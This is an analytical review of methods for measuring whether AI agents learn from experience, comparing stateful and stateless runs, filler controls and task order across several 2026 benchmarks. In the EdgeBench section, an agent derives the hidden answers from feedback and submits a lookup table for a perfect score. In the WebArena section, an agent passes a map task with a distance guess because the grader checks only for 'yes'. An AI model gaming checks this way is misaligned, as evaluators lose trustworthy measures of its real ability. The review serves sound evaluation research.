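Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, ran a test of this kind on AutoLab. They stopped each run near its midpoint and had two agents continue from the same half-finished solution. One agent carried on as normal. The other started with an empty context, and the researchers had deleted its notes and removed the comments from the code. They then compared only the next version each agent committed, because an agent that keeps working will soon rediscover what it has lost.

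Across 32 tasks scored from 0 to 1, experience changed the average score by between −0.013 (Kimi-K2.7-Code) and +0.145 (LongCat-2.0). Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model in the study, gained only 0.036. Kimi's average change was negative because a few unfinished versions scored zero; experience helped it on 17 tasks and hurt it on 10. Lessons therefore matter within a run, separately from the artefact, but for some strong models they make little difference from one version to the next. A small advantage at each step could still add up over dozens of steps. The test may also understate the value of experience because the saved solution already contains some of it, such as well-chosen parameter values that still work without the notes explaining how the agent found them.

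The opposite test keeps the lessons and removes the artefact. Li and colleagues had each model write down what it learned from a finished task, then gave it only those lessons for a different task. Over 19 tasks, the average score rose by 0.093 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, hardly changed for Opus 4.7 (+0.001) and fell by 0.017 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model can therefore improve a program over many hours without learning anything that helps it on the next task.

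ByteDance's researchers tested an intermediate set-up, called the Ralph loop, for a different purpose. The software starts a new agent at least every two hours, with an empty context but the same files, including a progress file with notes and past feedback. On 14 tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 with the loop and 42.6 in one continuing session, and GPT-5.4 averaged 27.6 and 26.1. Clearing the context did not lower either model's average score, whereas in the restart control, clearing everything at the same interval lowered Opus 4.8's score by nearly seven points. This suggests that most of the accumulated value is in the files, but the evidence is only tentative because the models and tasks differ. The loop keeps both the artefact and the notes, so it can't show which of them holds that value. The results varied a lot by task. For GPT-5.5, the loop raised the score on one groundwater problem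 from 38.5 to 62.2 and lowered it on a software task from 62.5 to 41.7.

On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 did better with a context window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000, even though it could keep files in both cases. If the larger window helped mainly by holding more accumulated experience, its advantage should grow as the history gets longer, but it fell from 5.8 points after two hours to 4.4 after twelve. This may be because scores were approaching their ceiling by then, or because a larger window helps with any big job from the start, whether or not the model is learning.

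An agent may also accumulate knowledge of the test. In an early version of a fluid-dynamics task in *EdgeBench*, the feedback included the error on each hidden case. One agent treated these errors as equations, worked out the hidden answers over more than 400 submissions and submitted a table of them, which scored a perfect 1.000. The best submission that used a physical model scored 0.165. In a comparison with restarts, this would look like a large benefit of experience, although the agent had learned nothing about fluids.

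### Comparing how fast models improve

*EdgeBench* also reports that agents' learning speed has doubled about every three months. Newer models start with more knowledge, so the researchers chose 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same, around 7 points on average. They defined learning speed as the average gain over the next two hours. Learning speed rose about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

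Matching the first attempts is a sensible precaution because it rules out the simplest explanation, that newer models just start higher. But a gain over two hours still mixes learning with coding skill. A model that writes better code will improve its program faster even if its tenth edit shows no more insight than its first. The researchers point out that the later models turned a larger share of their submissions into new best scores, so the trend isn't only due to submitting more often. A more skilful programmer would also do that, with or without learning. The restart control covers only Opus 4.8, so it can't show whether learning explains the trend across models.

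Choosing tasks by their first scores may also have exaggerated the trend. A newer model is usually better than an older one, so when its first attempt at a task scores no higher than the older model's, bad luck may be part of the reason. Its next attempts will then tend to improve just because the bad luck doesn't repeat. The noisier the first attempts were, the larger this effect would be.

Comparisons over longer periods are also complicated by agents that stop working early. Of the AutoLab runs that Zheng and colleagues studied, 66% ended because the agent decided it was done, typically after about a third of the available time. Once an agent stops, its best score stays flat, which flattens the average curve. Zheng and colleagues calculated that runs ending accounted for 28% of the slowdown between the early and late parts of the curve. Of seven models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 ranked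 sixth and seventh in improvement per hour allowed, but first and second in improvement per hour worked. The first ranking alone would make them look like the slowest learners. *EdgeBench* avoids most of this problem by having its software block agents' attempts to stop.

It couldn't avoid outages, however. GPT-5.4 had far more of them than GPT-5.5, especially after the sixth hour, and its later scores departed from the forecast based on the first 6.5 hours. The researchers argue that a long evaluation should include such interruptions because agents in real use face them too. That makes sense for a customer choosing a service, but it makes learning harder to measure, because the provider's outages may have caused part of the late flattening in GPT-5.4's curve.

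### Feedback and a second submission

The *Continual Learning Exam* gives agents another kind of second chance. The researchers tested 17 combinations of model and agent software on its 120 five-level ladders, always in the same order. If an agent fails a level, that ladder ends and the remaining levels count as failed.

Every system did the whole exam twice. In the first trial, each system could submit once per level and got no diagnostic feedback. In the second, an agent that failed learned which broad category of requirements it had missed, and could revise its work and submit once more. The share of levels completed rose in 16 of the 17 cases, with a median gain of 5.3 percentage points. The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, went from 42.2% to 47.7%.

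The second trial gave the agent both feedback and a second submission, so the gain may not come from feedback alone. A second submission without feedback could also help, though how much is hard to guess. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, one system passed the first level on 55% of ladders in the first trial and 62.5% in the second. If a retry without feedback had an independent 55% chance of passing, the second figure would have been about 80%. If the agent always repeated the same mistake, the retry would add nothing. The real effect is somewhere between these, so the retry could account for none of the gain or all of it. Separating the two effects would take a third trial with a second submission and no feedback.

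The ladder also magnifies any gain on the first level, because an agent that passes it on the second submission can attempt four more levels that would otherwise count as failures. In the second trial, the share of ladders on which Claude Sonnet 5 passed the first level rose by 9 percentage points, while the share on which it passed the fourth rose by 17. It also used about twice as many tokens, 1,009 million against 471 million. The two trials were separate runs, so chance also affects the results. DeepSeek V4 Pro in the OpenClaw software passed the second level on 13 ladders in the first trial but only 8 in the second, even though it had more opportunities in the second.

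Progress within the ladders is also hard to interpret. Among ladders where the agent had passed every earlier level, the median pass rate in the first trial rose from 50% at level two to 75% at level five. Yet the later levels appear harder, with an average of 37 requirements at level five against 19 at level one. Experience from earlier levels may be helping the agent, but the pass rate may also have risen because the harder ladders dropped out when the agent failed an earlier level.

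None of these figures shows how much an agent gains from remembering earlier ladders. Agents kept their notes and skills from one ladder to the next in both trials, so comparing the trials doesn't measure the effect of that memory. The *Continual Learning Exam* describes a comparison that would, in which the agent's software is reset to its starting state before every ladder while the model, tasks, feedback and budgets stay the same. It reports no results from such a run.

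## Comparing an agent with itself without its experience

Restarting an agent partway through a job removes its unfinished work along with what it has learned. This is much less of a problem with a series of separate tasks, because a fresh agent can attempt task 34 without having done the first 33. An evaluator can therefore run the same agent twice on the same tasks, once keeping its experience between tasks and once starting fresh on each task. Asawa and colleagues built Continual Learning Bench, released in June 2026, around this comparison.

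### Six series with something to learn

The benchmark has six series of tasks, and the tasks in each series share a structure that the agent can't know beforehand. In the sales series, for example, the agent forecasts demand for a fictional furniture chain with three shops, and each year it sees the past year's sales from only one of them. Sales of each product group grow at a constant rate, so an agent that keeps its old data can work out the rates, while a fresh agent has to guess them from a single year of one shop's sales. In the poker series, the agent plays 120 hands against opponents with fixed habits, such as one that calls every bet and never folds. Two or three experts reviewed each series to check that knowledge from early tasks would help with later ones.

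The gain on task $t$ is the stateful score minus the stateless one, $g_t = r_t^{sf} - r_t^{sl}$. The series use different units, such as profit in poker and accuracy in forecasting, so Asawa and colleagues also define a normalised gain:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}^{sf} - \bar{r}^{sl}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{sl}}$$

The bars mark averages over a series, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible average. Normalised gain is the share of the gap between the fresh agent's average and $r_{\max}$ that experience closed.

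The best system on the database series was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. It scored 8.2 points out of 40 (0.205 per question) when it started fresh each time, and 22.05 (0.551 per question) with experience. It therefore gained 0.346 per question out of a possible 0.795, a normalised gain of 43.6%.

Saved look-ups probably explain only part of the gain of 0.35 per question. To count the electronics reviews from verified purchases in question 8, an agent that has already noted the right table and column needs one query and scores 0.93. A fresh agent might need three queries and would still score 0.80, which is only 0.13 lower. In the results for Sonnet 4.6 with its full history, fresh attempts often scored zero, which happens when the agent gives a wrong answer or runs out of queries. Experience seems to help largely by preventing these failures.

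The designers change the database after question 20, and some of their changes produce no error message. They add a column with updated electronics prices but leave the old prices in place. They also split the review dates for musical instruments into year and month, and blank out 30% of the original values. An agent that relies on its notes can run its old query and get a plausible but wrong answer.

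Suppose the experienced agent uses two queries on question 20 and the fresh one uses eight. Their scores are 0.87 and 0.47, a gain of 0.40. On question 21, the experienced agent still uses the old price column and scores zero, while the fresh agent finds the new column after nine queries and scores 0.40. The gain on that question is −0.40, so the two gains sum to zero.

### Where experience helped and where it hurt

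Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and memory system, and all had a positive average gain, from 6.2% to 25.4%. The best was Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the context and no special memory software. More elaborate systems often did worse. For example, with GPT-5.4, keeping the whole history gained 20.1% and cost $18 for all six series, while ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost $63.

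The average combines very different results. The table compares the normalised gains, calculated from the reported totals, of Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history and Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad.

| Series | Tasks | What the agent can learn | Gain, whole history | Gain, notepad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio spectrum | 90 | Which channels are in use, even when silent | 24% | 23% |
| Code repositories | 19 | Where the code and tests are | 23% | 8% |
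| Medical studies | 20 | What drives survival across differing studies | 7% | 16% |
| Database | 40 | Table layout and units | 25% | 11% |
| Poker | 120 | Opponents' habits | 3% | −25% |
| Sales | 12 | Growth rates shared across shops | 71% | 75% |
| Average | | | 25% | 18% |

Nearly half of the top system's average gain comes from the sales series, which has only 12 tasks. Without that series, the average gain would be 16%.

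Experience lowered the total score in 16 of the 72 pairings of system and series. The largest loss, relative to the fresh agent's room for improvement, was in the medical series, where GPT-5.4 with a notepad had a normalised gain of −48%. The next largest was in poker, where Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the larger of the two forced opening bets) without its notepad and 115 with it. The opponent changes after hands 20, 50, 60 and 95, so the agent may have wrongly applied its notes on one opponent to the next. But Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history faced the same changes and gained slightly, so the changes alone can't explain the loss.

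The best system's normalised gain of 25.4% somewhat understates how much it learned of what it could have, because part of the room for improvement is out of reach for any agent. A perfect score on the database series requires answering every question without a query, including the first, when even an ideal learner knows nothing about the tables. In the radio series, the scoring counts channels that don't appear until later stages.

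### Using old knowledge and adapting to change

Asawa and colleagues also divide gain into stability, the reuse of old knowledge, and plasticity, the use of new information. They call a stretch of tasks under the same conditions a variant. On the first task of a variant, the agent has only its earlier experience to draw on, so the gain on those tasks counts as stability. The gain on all the other tasks counts as plasticity:

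$$\hat{g} = f_B\,\frac{\bar{r}_B^{sf} - \bar{r}_B^{sl}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{sl}} + f_W\,\frac{\bar{r}_W^{sf} - \bar{r}_W^{sl}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{sl}}$$

$B$ stands for the first tasks of variants and $W$ for the tasks within them, and $f_B$ and $f_W$ are their shares of the series. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the most stability, while ACE and GPT-5.4 with its whole history had almost none. Claude Code and keeping the whole history gave the most plasticity.

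The transcripts show clear examples of both kinds of failure. In one sales run, the agent let the latest feedback override years of evidence. It decided it had forecast too many sales of a king-size bed in New York, and predicted about 230 a year for the next five years. A year later, it decided this was too low and forecast growth of 16% a year, up to 580 beds. In a medical run, the agent had seen the relevant variables in earlier studies, but dismissed 28 of the 36 patient groups as belonging to "a different study schema" and gave all 28 the same estimate.

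However, the formula itself measures stability poorly. If the migration marks the boundary in the database series, only questions 1 and 21 count towards stability. The agent has no experience at question 1, so any gain there is luck, and only question 21 can provide evidence of stability. Because the formula weights each part by its number of tasks, an agent with the same gain on all 40 questions would have only 5% of its gain counted as stability. If a fact from question 3 helps the agent with question 30, the formula counts this as plasticity, although the agent is reusing old knowledge. Comparing the average gain per task just before and just after each change would be easier to interpret.

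### One baseline run against five

Asawa and colleagues repeated nearly every stateful run five times, shuffling the tasks within each variant where the series allowed it. They ran each stateless baseline only once, because order can't affect an agent that remembers nothing. But such an agent's results can still vary by chance. Language models usually give varying answers to the same prompt, so a fresh agent may solve a question in one run and fail it in the next.

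The printed margins of error appear to leave out this luck. For Claude Code on the database series, the total score is 22.053 ± 1.182 and the gain is 13.853 ± 1.182. The two margins also match for every other system with repeated runs, in all six series, as they would if the analysis treated the baseline as an exact number.

If one baseline run varies as much as one stateful run, with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of the gain is

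$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5} + 1} \approx 1.10\,\sigma$$

while the printed figure is $\sigma/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45\,\sigma$. The true error would be about 2.4 times as large. A database gain of 13.9 would remain convincing with an error of 2.9. In poker, Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history gained 23.2 ± 19.5, and with an error of about 48 that figure would say very little. Baselines may vary less than stateful runs, though, because a fresh agent's early mistakes can't spread to later tasks.

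The baseline is the total score minus the gain, and the baselines suggest that the problem differs between series. In the radio series, all 12 baselines are 19.76, whatever the model. A fresh agent can do little more than report the signals in the current scan, so luck hardly affects its score. In poker, GPT-5.4's baselines range from 64.5 to 141.9 across five kinds of agent software. Some of this spread may come from the software, but it is wider than the largest poker gain of any system, 58.5.

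In the medical series, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of the 12 systems but the lowest score with experience. Its gain was large because its baseline was −1.58, while the same model's baseline in the whole-history software was 0.58. The two agents should behave similarly when the notepad and the history are empty, so a second baseline run would have been useful.

*Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) uses the average of five stateless runs as the baseline for every method tested with the same model and tasks. An error in this baseline shifts every method's gain equally, so it can't change their ranking, but it can make all of them look better or worse than no memory. The baseline runs also don't use each method's own software, so part of a method's gain may come from better prompts. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) instead compares each method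 with a stateless run that uses the same model and random seed.

Another weakness is that Asawa and colleagues give no dates for the stateful or stateless runs. They reached the models through the providers' own services, so part of the gain may come from a model update between the runs. Running a stateless copy alongside each of the five stateful runs would address both problems, but would cost more.

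### The same tasks in the same order

Mirtaheri and colleagues avoid most of these problems in a November 2026 study. They used Qwen3.5-9B, a small model whose weights they held, so no provider could change it during the study. The agent worked on 109 tasks in four environments: 22 bug reports for a Python library, 21 file-management jobs in a set of simulated apps, 22 measurements in a simulated science lab, and 44 faulty queries on a financial database. It went through each environment in five random orders, and a stateless version did the same tasks in the same orders. An attempt at a task counted towards the agent's score only if the agent had not yet learned from that task.

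Keeping past attempts in the context raised the average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4% under the best of four rules for what to keep. Under that rule, the agent stored one successful attempt per task until it used up its allowance of about 76,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). Success rose from 13% to 33% on the Python library, from 58% to 78% in the apps, from 16% to 53% in the lab and from 28.5% to 32.7% on the financial database.

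The experienced agent did better than the inexperienced one in all 20 comparisons, one for each task order in each environment. If experience made no difference, this would be about as likely as 20 heads in a row. Rules that also stored failed attempts were less reliable. In one order of the app tasks, such a rule lowered success from 57% to 46%.

The size of the gain depends on the setup. The 21 app tasks come from seven templates with three versions each, so the agent could often consult a solved version of nearly the same task. It also made 32 attempts at every task and kept a good one. An agent that had only one attempt at each task would collect successful examples more slowly.

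Using the same task order for both versions of the agent helps more with tracking the gain over the run than with comparing overall averages. When the orders match, both versions attempt the same task at every position. The fresh agent's overall average is the same in any order, apart from luck, because every order contains all the tasks and its chance of solving a task doesn't depend on the task's position.

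Comparing agents in the same order also helps when both agents learn. The best memory rule and the same rule combined with weight updates both had their lowest averages in the third of the five orders, at 46.4% and 46.8% respectively. Comparing one method's result in the third order with the other's in the first would have made an effect of the order look like a difference between the methods.

Because order can't affect the stateless runs, the differences between them show how much results vary by chance. On the Python library, their success rates ranged from 10.8% to 16.5%, even though each rate is an average over 352 attempts. In a follow-up test on the financial database, two new baselines scored 30.8% and 26.8%. With one attempt per task instead of 16, this noise would be about four times as large, which is another reason to run more than one baseline in Continual Learning Bench.

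### Gain is a net figure

An agent with experience has lessons from earlier tasks, but it also has more text to process. If the lessons raise its score by 18 points and the extra text lowers it by 8, the gain is 10. A gain of zero could come from worthless notes that don't affect the score, in which case the agent needs better notes. It could also come from good notes whose extra text lowers the score as much as the lessons raise it, in which case the agent may only need shorter notes.

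In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) measured how much a growing context can hurt an agent's performance. They kept the instructions for 15 office tasks the same while adding material to the environment. In one task, the agent collects exam dates from a course website and from emails and puts them in a spreadsheet. A program can add courses, announcements and emails until the material reaches a chosen length, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. The researchers tested models from late 2025 on 75 versions of the tasks at each length.

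| Length of material (tokens) | 8,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

With longer material, the agents made mistakes that were rare with shorter material. One read the first 100 products in a shop's catalogue, found no match and stopped, although the catalogue had more than 200. Another correctly read a vibration measurement of 1.61 and later wrote it down as 2.46.

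These drops probably overstate how much carrying old experience hurts performance. An agent can ignore an old transcript, but it has to search all of a longer course list, so the list adds work as well as text. At 256,000 tokens, the material also exceeds the context windows of Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

Zeng and colleagues also tried reducing the text in the context without changing the environment. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.2's success rose from 38.7% to 49.3% when it could process search results with code instead of reading them all. But code also makes it easier to go through every page of a catalogue, so the reduced context may not explain the whole gain. Deleting old search results raised success only to 40.0%, one more task out of 75. This was a weak test because deletion started at 200,000 tokens, and GPT-5.2's runs averaged only 141,000.

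The content of an agent's experience can also harm its performance. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that agents with stored attempts saved effort by looking up far less documentation, but often skipped checks that the current task needed. On the last database task in one order, the fresh agent ran a test query in all 16 attempts and the experienced agent in none. Both failed every time, so skipping the query didn't lower the experienced agent's score on that task. Over the whole series, however, the experienced agent submitted more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

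### Equally long experience that shouldn't help

To separate the value of the lessons from the cost of the extra text, an evaluator can add a third version of the agent. It receives as much text as the experienced agent, but the text has nothing useful in it. The gain then splits into two parts:

$$Y_{\text{real}} - Y_{\text{none}} = [Y_{\text{real}} - Y_{\text{filler}}] + [Y_{\text{filler}} - Y_{\text{none}}]$$

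The first bracket is the value of the content, and the second is the effect of carrying that much text. In the example above, a fresh agent might score 50%, an agent with filler 42% and an agent with real notes 60%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise argues that testing memory requires at least three versions of the agent, all with the same model, prompt, token budget and scoring.

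The choice of filler affects the answer, because most kinds leave something useful in place:

| Replacement for the real experience | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|
| Meaningless symbols | Length and layout only |
| Notes from another environment | General working habits |
| Notes on another task in the same environment | Habits and knowledge of the environment |
| The agent's own history with its steps shuffled | Nearly all the facts, but not the procedures |

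Several studies from 2026 ran some version of this control. *VibeMemBench* (2026) has 111 coding tasks, each with a lesson from earlier work on the same repository. As a control, the researchers gave three models a passage of everyday sentences unrelated to software.

| Model | No memory | Useful lesson | Irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.1% | 67.1% | 63.7% |
| GLM-5 | 55.0% | 57.4% | 54.3% |
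| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 69.8% | 74.3% | 69.1% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the same with the lessons as with no memory, but 3.4 points higher with the lessons than with the irrelevant passage. This only suggests that the content of the lessons helped, because the margins of error for all the changes from no memory include zero and the passage wasn't the same length as the lessons. The researchers had also kept only tasks on which a lesson had helped another model, so these figures don't show how often memory helps in general.

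Shorter attempts are a common sign of learning, but they are weak evidence unless the evaluator has also tried filler, because an agent may finish sooner just because there is more text in its context. Mirtaheri and colleagues take shorter attempts as consistent with an agent reusing what it knows, but in *VibeMemBench* the irrelevant passage also shortened attempts. It cut 3.2 steps for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with 2.7 for the useful lesson, and 7.8 steps for GLM-5, compared with 10.9 for the useful lesson.

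*VibeMemBench* also has more direct evidence that the length of a memory record does harm. In 62 cases, a memory system had supplied a bulky record with instructions left over from an old task, and the agent did worse than with no memory. Deleting the lines with the instructions recovered an average of 0.60 successes per four runs, while deleting the same number of other lines at random recovered 0.48. So most of the harm came from the amount of text rather than from the old instructions.

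*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) comes closer to matching length. It studies agents that save notes to files because their software clears the context during long tasks. The researchers copied each run just after the first clearing. One copy kept its notes, one got blank files, and one got notes of matching length from another task in the same environment. Compared with intact notes, blank files lowered success by 14.1 points and notes from the other task lowered it by 11.5.

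The agent therefore scored 2.6 points higher with the wrong notes than with none, so this experiment gives no sign that the extra text did harm. The notes may have helped because they described the right environment. They also recorded progress on an unfinished task, so the experiment tests how well the agent continues a task more than how well it learns from earlier ones.

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four memory systems in nine environments. They found that the effect of removing or replacing an agent's experience depends on whether that experience is raw (full records of past attempts) or condensed into short lessons. On most tasks, replacing raw records with irrelevant ones hurt performance about as much as removing them, so the agents were using the records' content.

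The result was different for ReasoningBank, a system that stores only condensed lessons. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant advice, or even with meaningless symbols, made little difference and sometimes raised success. Comparing the system with a stateless agent would have attributed the whole improvement to learning, although much of it seems to come from having any text where the lessons would be. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the improvement may come from the text's layout or style.

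Mirtaheri and colleagues ran a related test by moving stored attempts from one environment to another. Attempts from each of the other three environments raised success on the Python library and lowered it in the apps. Some of the gain on the library may therefore come from general habits, such as submitting an answer before time runs out, rather than from knowing the library's code. In the apps, only the agent's experience with the apps themselves helped, which is better evidence that it had learned something specific to them.

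Continual Learning Bench has no such control, and its poker series would be a good place to add one. Sonnet 4.6 won about 115 big blinds over 120 hands with its own notes and about 317 without notes. It could play the same hands with equally long notes about a different card game. If it still won only about 115, the problem would probably be the extra text or the notepad software. If it won about 317, the problem would be what it wrote about its opponents.

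## What happens when the tasks are put in another order

Comparing an agent with a stateless copy shows how much its experience helped in one order of tasks. In another order, the agent would pick up different lessons at different times, and those lessons might help more, help less or do harm. Ye and colleagues at Salesforce tested this on agents that use websites.

They chose two memory systems. Agent Workflow Memory writes a short step-by-step recipe after each successful task and puts all its recipes into the agent's context. ReasoningBank writes up to three general lessons after every task, whether the agent succeeded or failed, and retrieves only those that best match the current task. The researchers told both systems whether the agent had actually succeeded. Earlier studies had a model judge this, and Ye and colleagues found its judgments unreliable.

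The agents worked on three benchmarks. WebArena has 812 tasks on a shop, the shop's administration pages, the code-hosting site GitLab, a Reddit forum and a map, and some of its tasks span several sites. VisualWebArena has 910 tasks that also require the agent to understand images. SCUBA has 267 usable tasks in customer-management software. GPT-5-mini did the tasks and wrote the memories, and the researchers ran every setting three times. They also ran the WebArena and VisualWebArena tasks in two random orders, three times each, but kept SCUBA in its default order.

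| Benchmark and memory system | No memory | Default order | Shuffle 1 | Shuffle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.8% | 54.1% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.8% | 56.3% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.9% | 54.5% | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.9% | 55.6% | 56.0% | 56.4% |

On WebArena, ReasoningBank raised the success rate by 1.5 points in the default order, a gain small enough to be chance, and lowered it by an average of 4.5 points in the shuffled orders. On VisualWebArena, it did slightly better in both shuffled orders than in the default one. Shuffling hurt three of the four combinations of benchmark and memory system, and did by far the most harm on WebArena.

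### A default order that runs from easy to hard

The default order follows the tasks' ID numbers. Ye and colleagues found its easy-to-hard pattern by plotting the success rate of the agent without memory, averaged over 30 tasks at a time. This agent can't get better or worse with practice, so a trend in its scores suggests that the tasks change in difficulty. Two of the three plots fall from around 75% to below 40%. The third also starts high but then goes up and down.

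Subtracting the stateless agent's score at each position corrects for the rising difficulty. But it doesn't show whether the gain would be the same in another order, because the order may change what the agent learns.

Starting with easy tasks could help an agent build up good memories. If an agent using ReasoningBank succeeded on 75 of its first 100 tasks in the default order but only 55 in a shuffled one, it would draw 25 sets of lessons from failures in the default order and 45 in the shuffled one. Lessons from failures are often wrong guesses about what went wrong. They can't fully explain the effect of task order, though, because Agent Workflow Memory stores nothing from failed tasks, and its WebArena score still fell by nearly 5 points in random order, compared with about 6 for ReasoningBank.

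It also isn't certain that difficulty is what matters, because a random shuffle destroys every pattern in the default order at once. For example, if variants of the same request are numbered consecutively in the benchmark, the default order would let an agent reuse a recipe right after writing it, while a shuffle would scatter the variants among hundreds of other tasks. Running the tasks from hard to easy, with variants kept together, would help separate these explanations, but Ye and colleagues didn't try this.

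The paper concludes that the agents get worse when the baseline is strong or the tasks come in random order. That is a fair description of the WebArena scores, but a benefit that depends on an easy-to-hard order can still be learning. A pupil who can follow calculus only after a year of algebra has still learned calculus. If the gain in the default order is real, it is the learning effect under that schedule, and it would be a mistake to promise the same gain to someone whose tasks arrive in random order.

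This matters for published results because studies of these memory systems usually use the default order. The ReasoningBank paper reports a rise in success rate from 46.7% to 53.9% on 684 WebArena tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Ye and colleagues ran the same model on all 812 tasks, ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 49.0% to 51.0% in the default order but lowered it to 48.0% in Shuffle 1.

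There are only two shuffles, but their scores are within a point of each other for each memory system on each benchmark, so one unusual order is unlikely to have caused the drop on WebArena. The shuffles are much weaker evidence about how bad the worst orders are. If one order in ten were disastrous, two random shuffles would both miss those orders 81% of the time.

### The missing baseline

A more serious weakness is that Ye and colleagues report results for the agent without memory only in the default order, and they compare the shuffled runs with that baseline. Order shouldn't affect the average score of an agent that remembers nothing, but only if every task starts with the website in the same condition.

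Some WebArena tasks require the agent to change a site, and the scoring program checks the site's final state. If an agent opens an issue in a GitLab project and a later task is to count the project's open issues, an agent that counts correctly will fail because the answer key is out of date. If the default order puts most of the look-up tasks before the tasks that change things, shuffling would lower every agent's score, whether or not the agent has memory. Ye and colleagues don't say whether they restored the websites between tasks.

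Their results for separate sites give some reason to worry. The table shows how many points higher or lower the score was with ReasoningBank than without memory. It includes two other models, which the researchers tested in the default order and Shuffle 1.

| WebArena tasks | GPT-5-mini, default order | GPT-5-mini, Shuffle 1 | GPT-OSS-120B, Shuffle 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Shuffle 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
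| GitLab | +5.4 | −8.2 | −10.9 | −4.5 |
| Shop administration | −2.0 | −6.6 | −6.3 | −2.0 |
| Shopping | +7.0 | −3.4 | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| Map | −4.6 | −6.4 | +0.9 | +3.1 |
| Reddit | +1.6 | +3.1 | +3.5 | +3.5 |
| Several sites | −6.2 | −6.9 | −1.4 | −0.7 |
| All tasks | +1.5 | −5.0 | −3.6 | −1.0 |

All three models scored lower on GitLab and the two shop sites, and higher on Reddit. The two memory systems also had similar scores. On GitLab, GPT-5-mini scored 53.9% without memory. In the shuffled orders, it scored 46.7% and 44.6% with Agent Workflow Memory, and 45.7% and 46.3% with ReasoningBank. It would be a little surprising if two such different systems had learned equally harmful things in two different random orders, but leftover changes to the site would easily produce this pattern. The map results also fit this explanation, because looking up a route changes nothing on the map, and GPT-5-mini's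 loss there was nearly as large in the default order as in the shuffled ones.

However, users can change the forum too, and shuffling did no harm there. GitLab tasks might just be unusually sensitive to what an agent learned first. The researchers estimate that one WebArena run without memory costs about $25, so three such runs in each shuffled order would cost around $150 in total. If this baseline also fell by four or five points, the harm attributed to memory would almost disappear.

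### How a bad lesson spreads

Ye and colleagues also found that runs in the same order can turn out quite differently. On GitLab, the best and worst of three runs were 4.4 points apart without memory and 7.8 points apart with ReasoningBank. The researchers divided the three benchmarks into 12 groups of tasks and compared both memory systems with the baseline on each group. The standard deviation between runs was higher with memory than without in 17 of these 24 comparisons, and more than 50% higher in 11 of them.

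This evidence for greater variation is weaker than it looks, because three runs give only a very rough estimate of a standard deviation and the 24 comparisons share 12 baselines. On SCUBA's administration tasks, the three baseline runs happened to have a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, so both memory systems appear to have increased it at least fivefold. The increase also seems to depend on the model. Across the default order and Shuffle 1 on WebArena, ReasoningBank increased the variation in 8 of 12 cases for GPT-5-mini, 7 for GPT-OSS-120B and 5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

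One case clearly shows how the effects of early luck can grow. The directions page on WebArena's map site sometimes fails to load. In one task, the agent had to check whether it could drive from Pittsburgh's airport to Duquesne University within an hour. It couldn't get a route, so it took the coordinates from the web address and used the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere, to get 21.7 kilometres. It then added 30% for bends in the road, estimated a drive of 20 to 40 minutes and answered yes. The agent passed because the scoring program only checked for the word "yes".

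It then saved a lesson recommending this method as a reliable fallback, and ReasoningBank retrieved the lesson for later map tasks. The method sometimes gave the right answer again, which produced more lessons of the same kind. Whether a run began to rely on the method was partly luck, but runs that did so earlier used it more often. The gap between the best and worst runs on the map tasks grew from 2.8 points without memory to 8.3 with ReasoningBank.

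Changing the order could have the same effect by moving the lucky guess earlier or later. But on the map tasks, ReasoningBank averaged 48.6% in the default order and about 49% across the two shuffles. So the haversine habit helps explain why runs differ, but not why shuffling lowered the overall WebArena score.

Many of the other bad lessons came from gaps in the memory system's information. It recommended programming interfaces to an agent that could only use a browser, and it recommended asking the user for confirmation when no user was there, which could leave the agent waiting until its time ran out. In another task, a user with jaw bruxism (teeth grinding) asked to see something that would help. The agent was supposed to find a mouth guard in the shop but gave medical advice instead. After failing, it saved a lesson about gathering patient details before giving such advice.

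Ye and colleagues tried to prevent such lessons by changing what ReasoningBank received when it wrote them. They added the scoring rules for the task the agent had just finished, a record of which clicks had failed, and a new prompt with an instruction to avoid the unusable strategies. The score rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in Shuffle 1 and by 1.1 points in Shuffle 2, and it held steady in the default order. They calculate that these changes recovered 31% of the drop.

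This is the best evidence that memory caused part of the drop, since better notes can't undo leftover changes to a website. But both shuffled scores were still below the 54.8% the agent scored without memory. The repair also relied on scoring rules that an agent in ordinary use would rarely have.

### Two studies in which order hardly mattered

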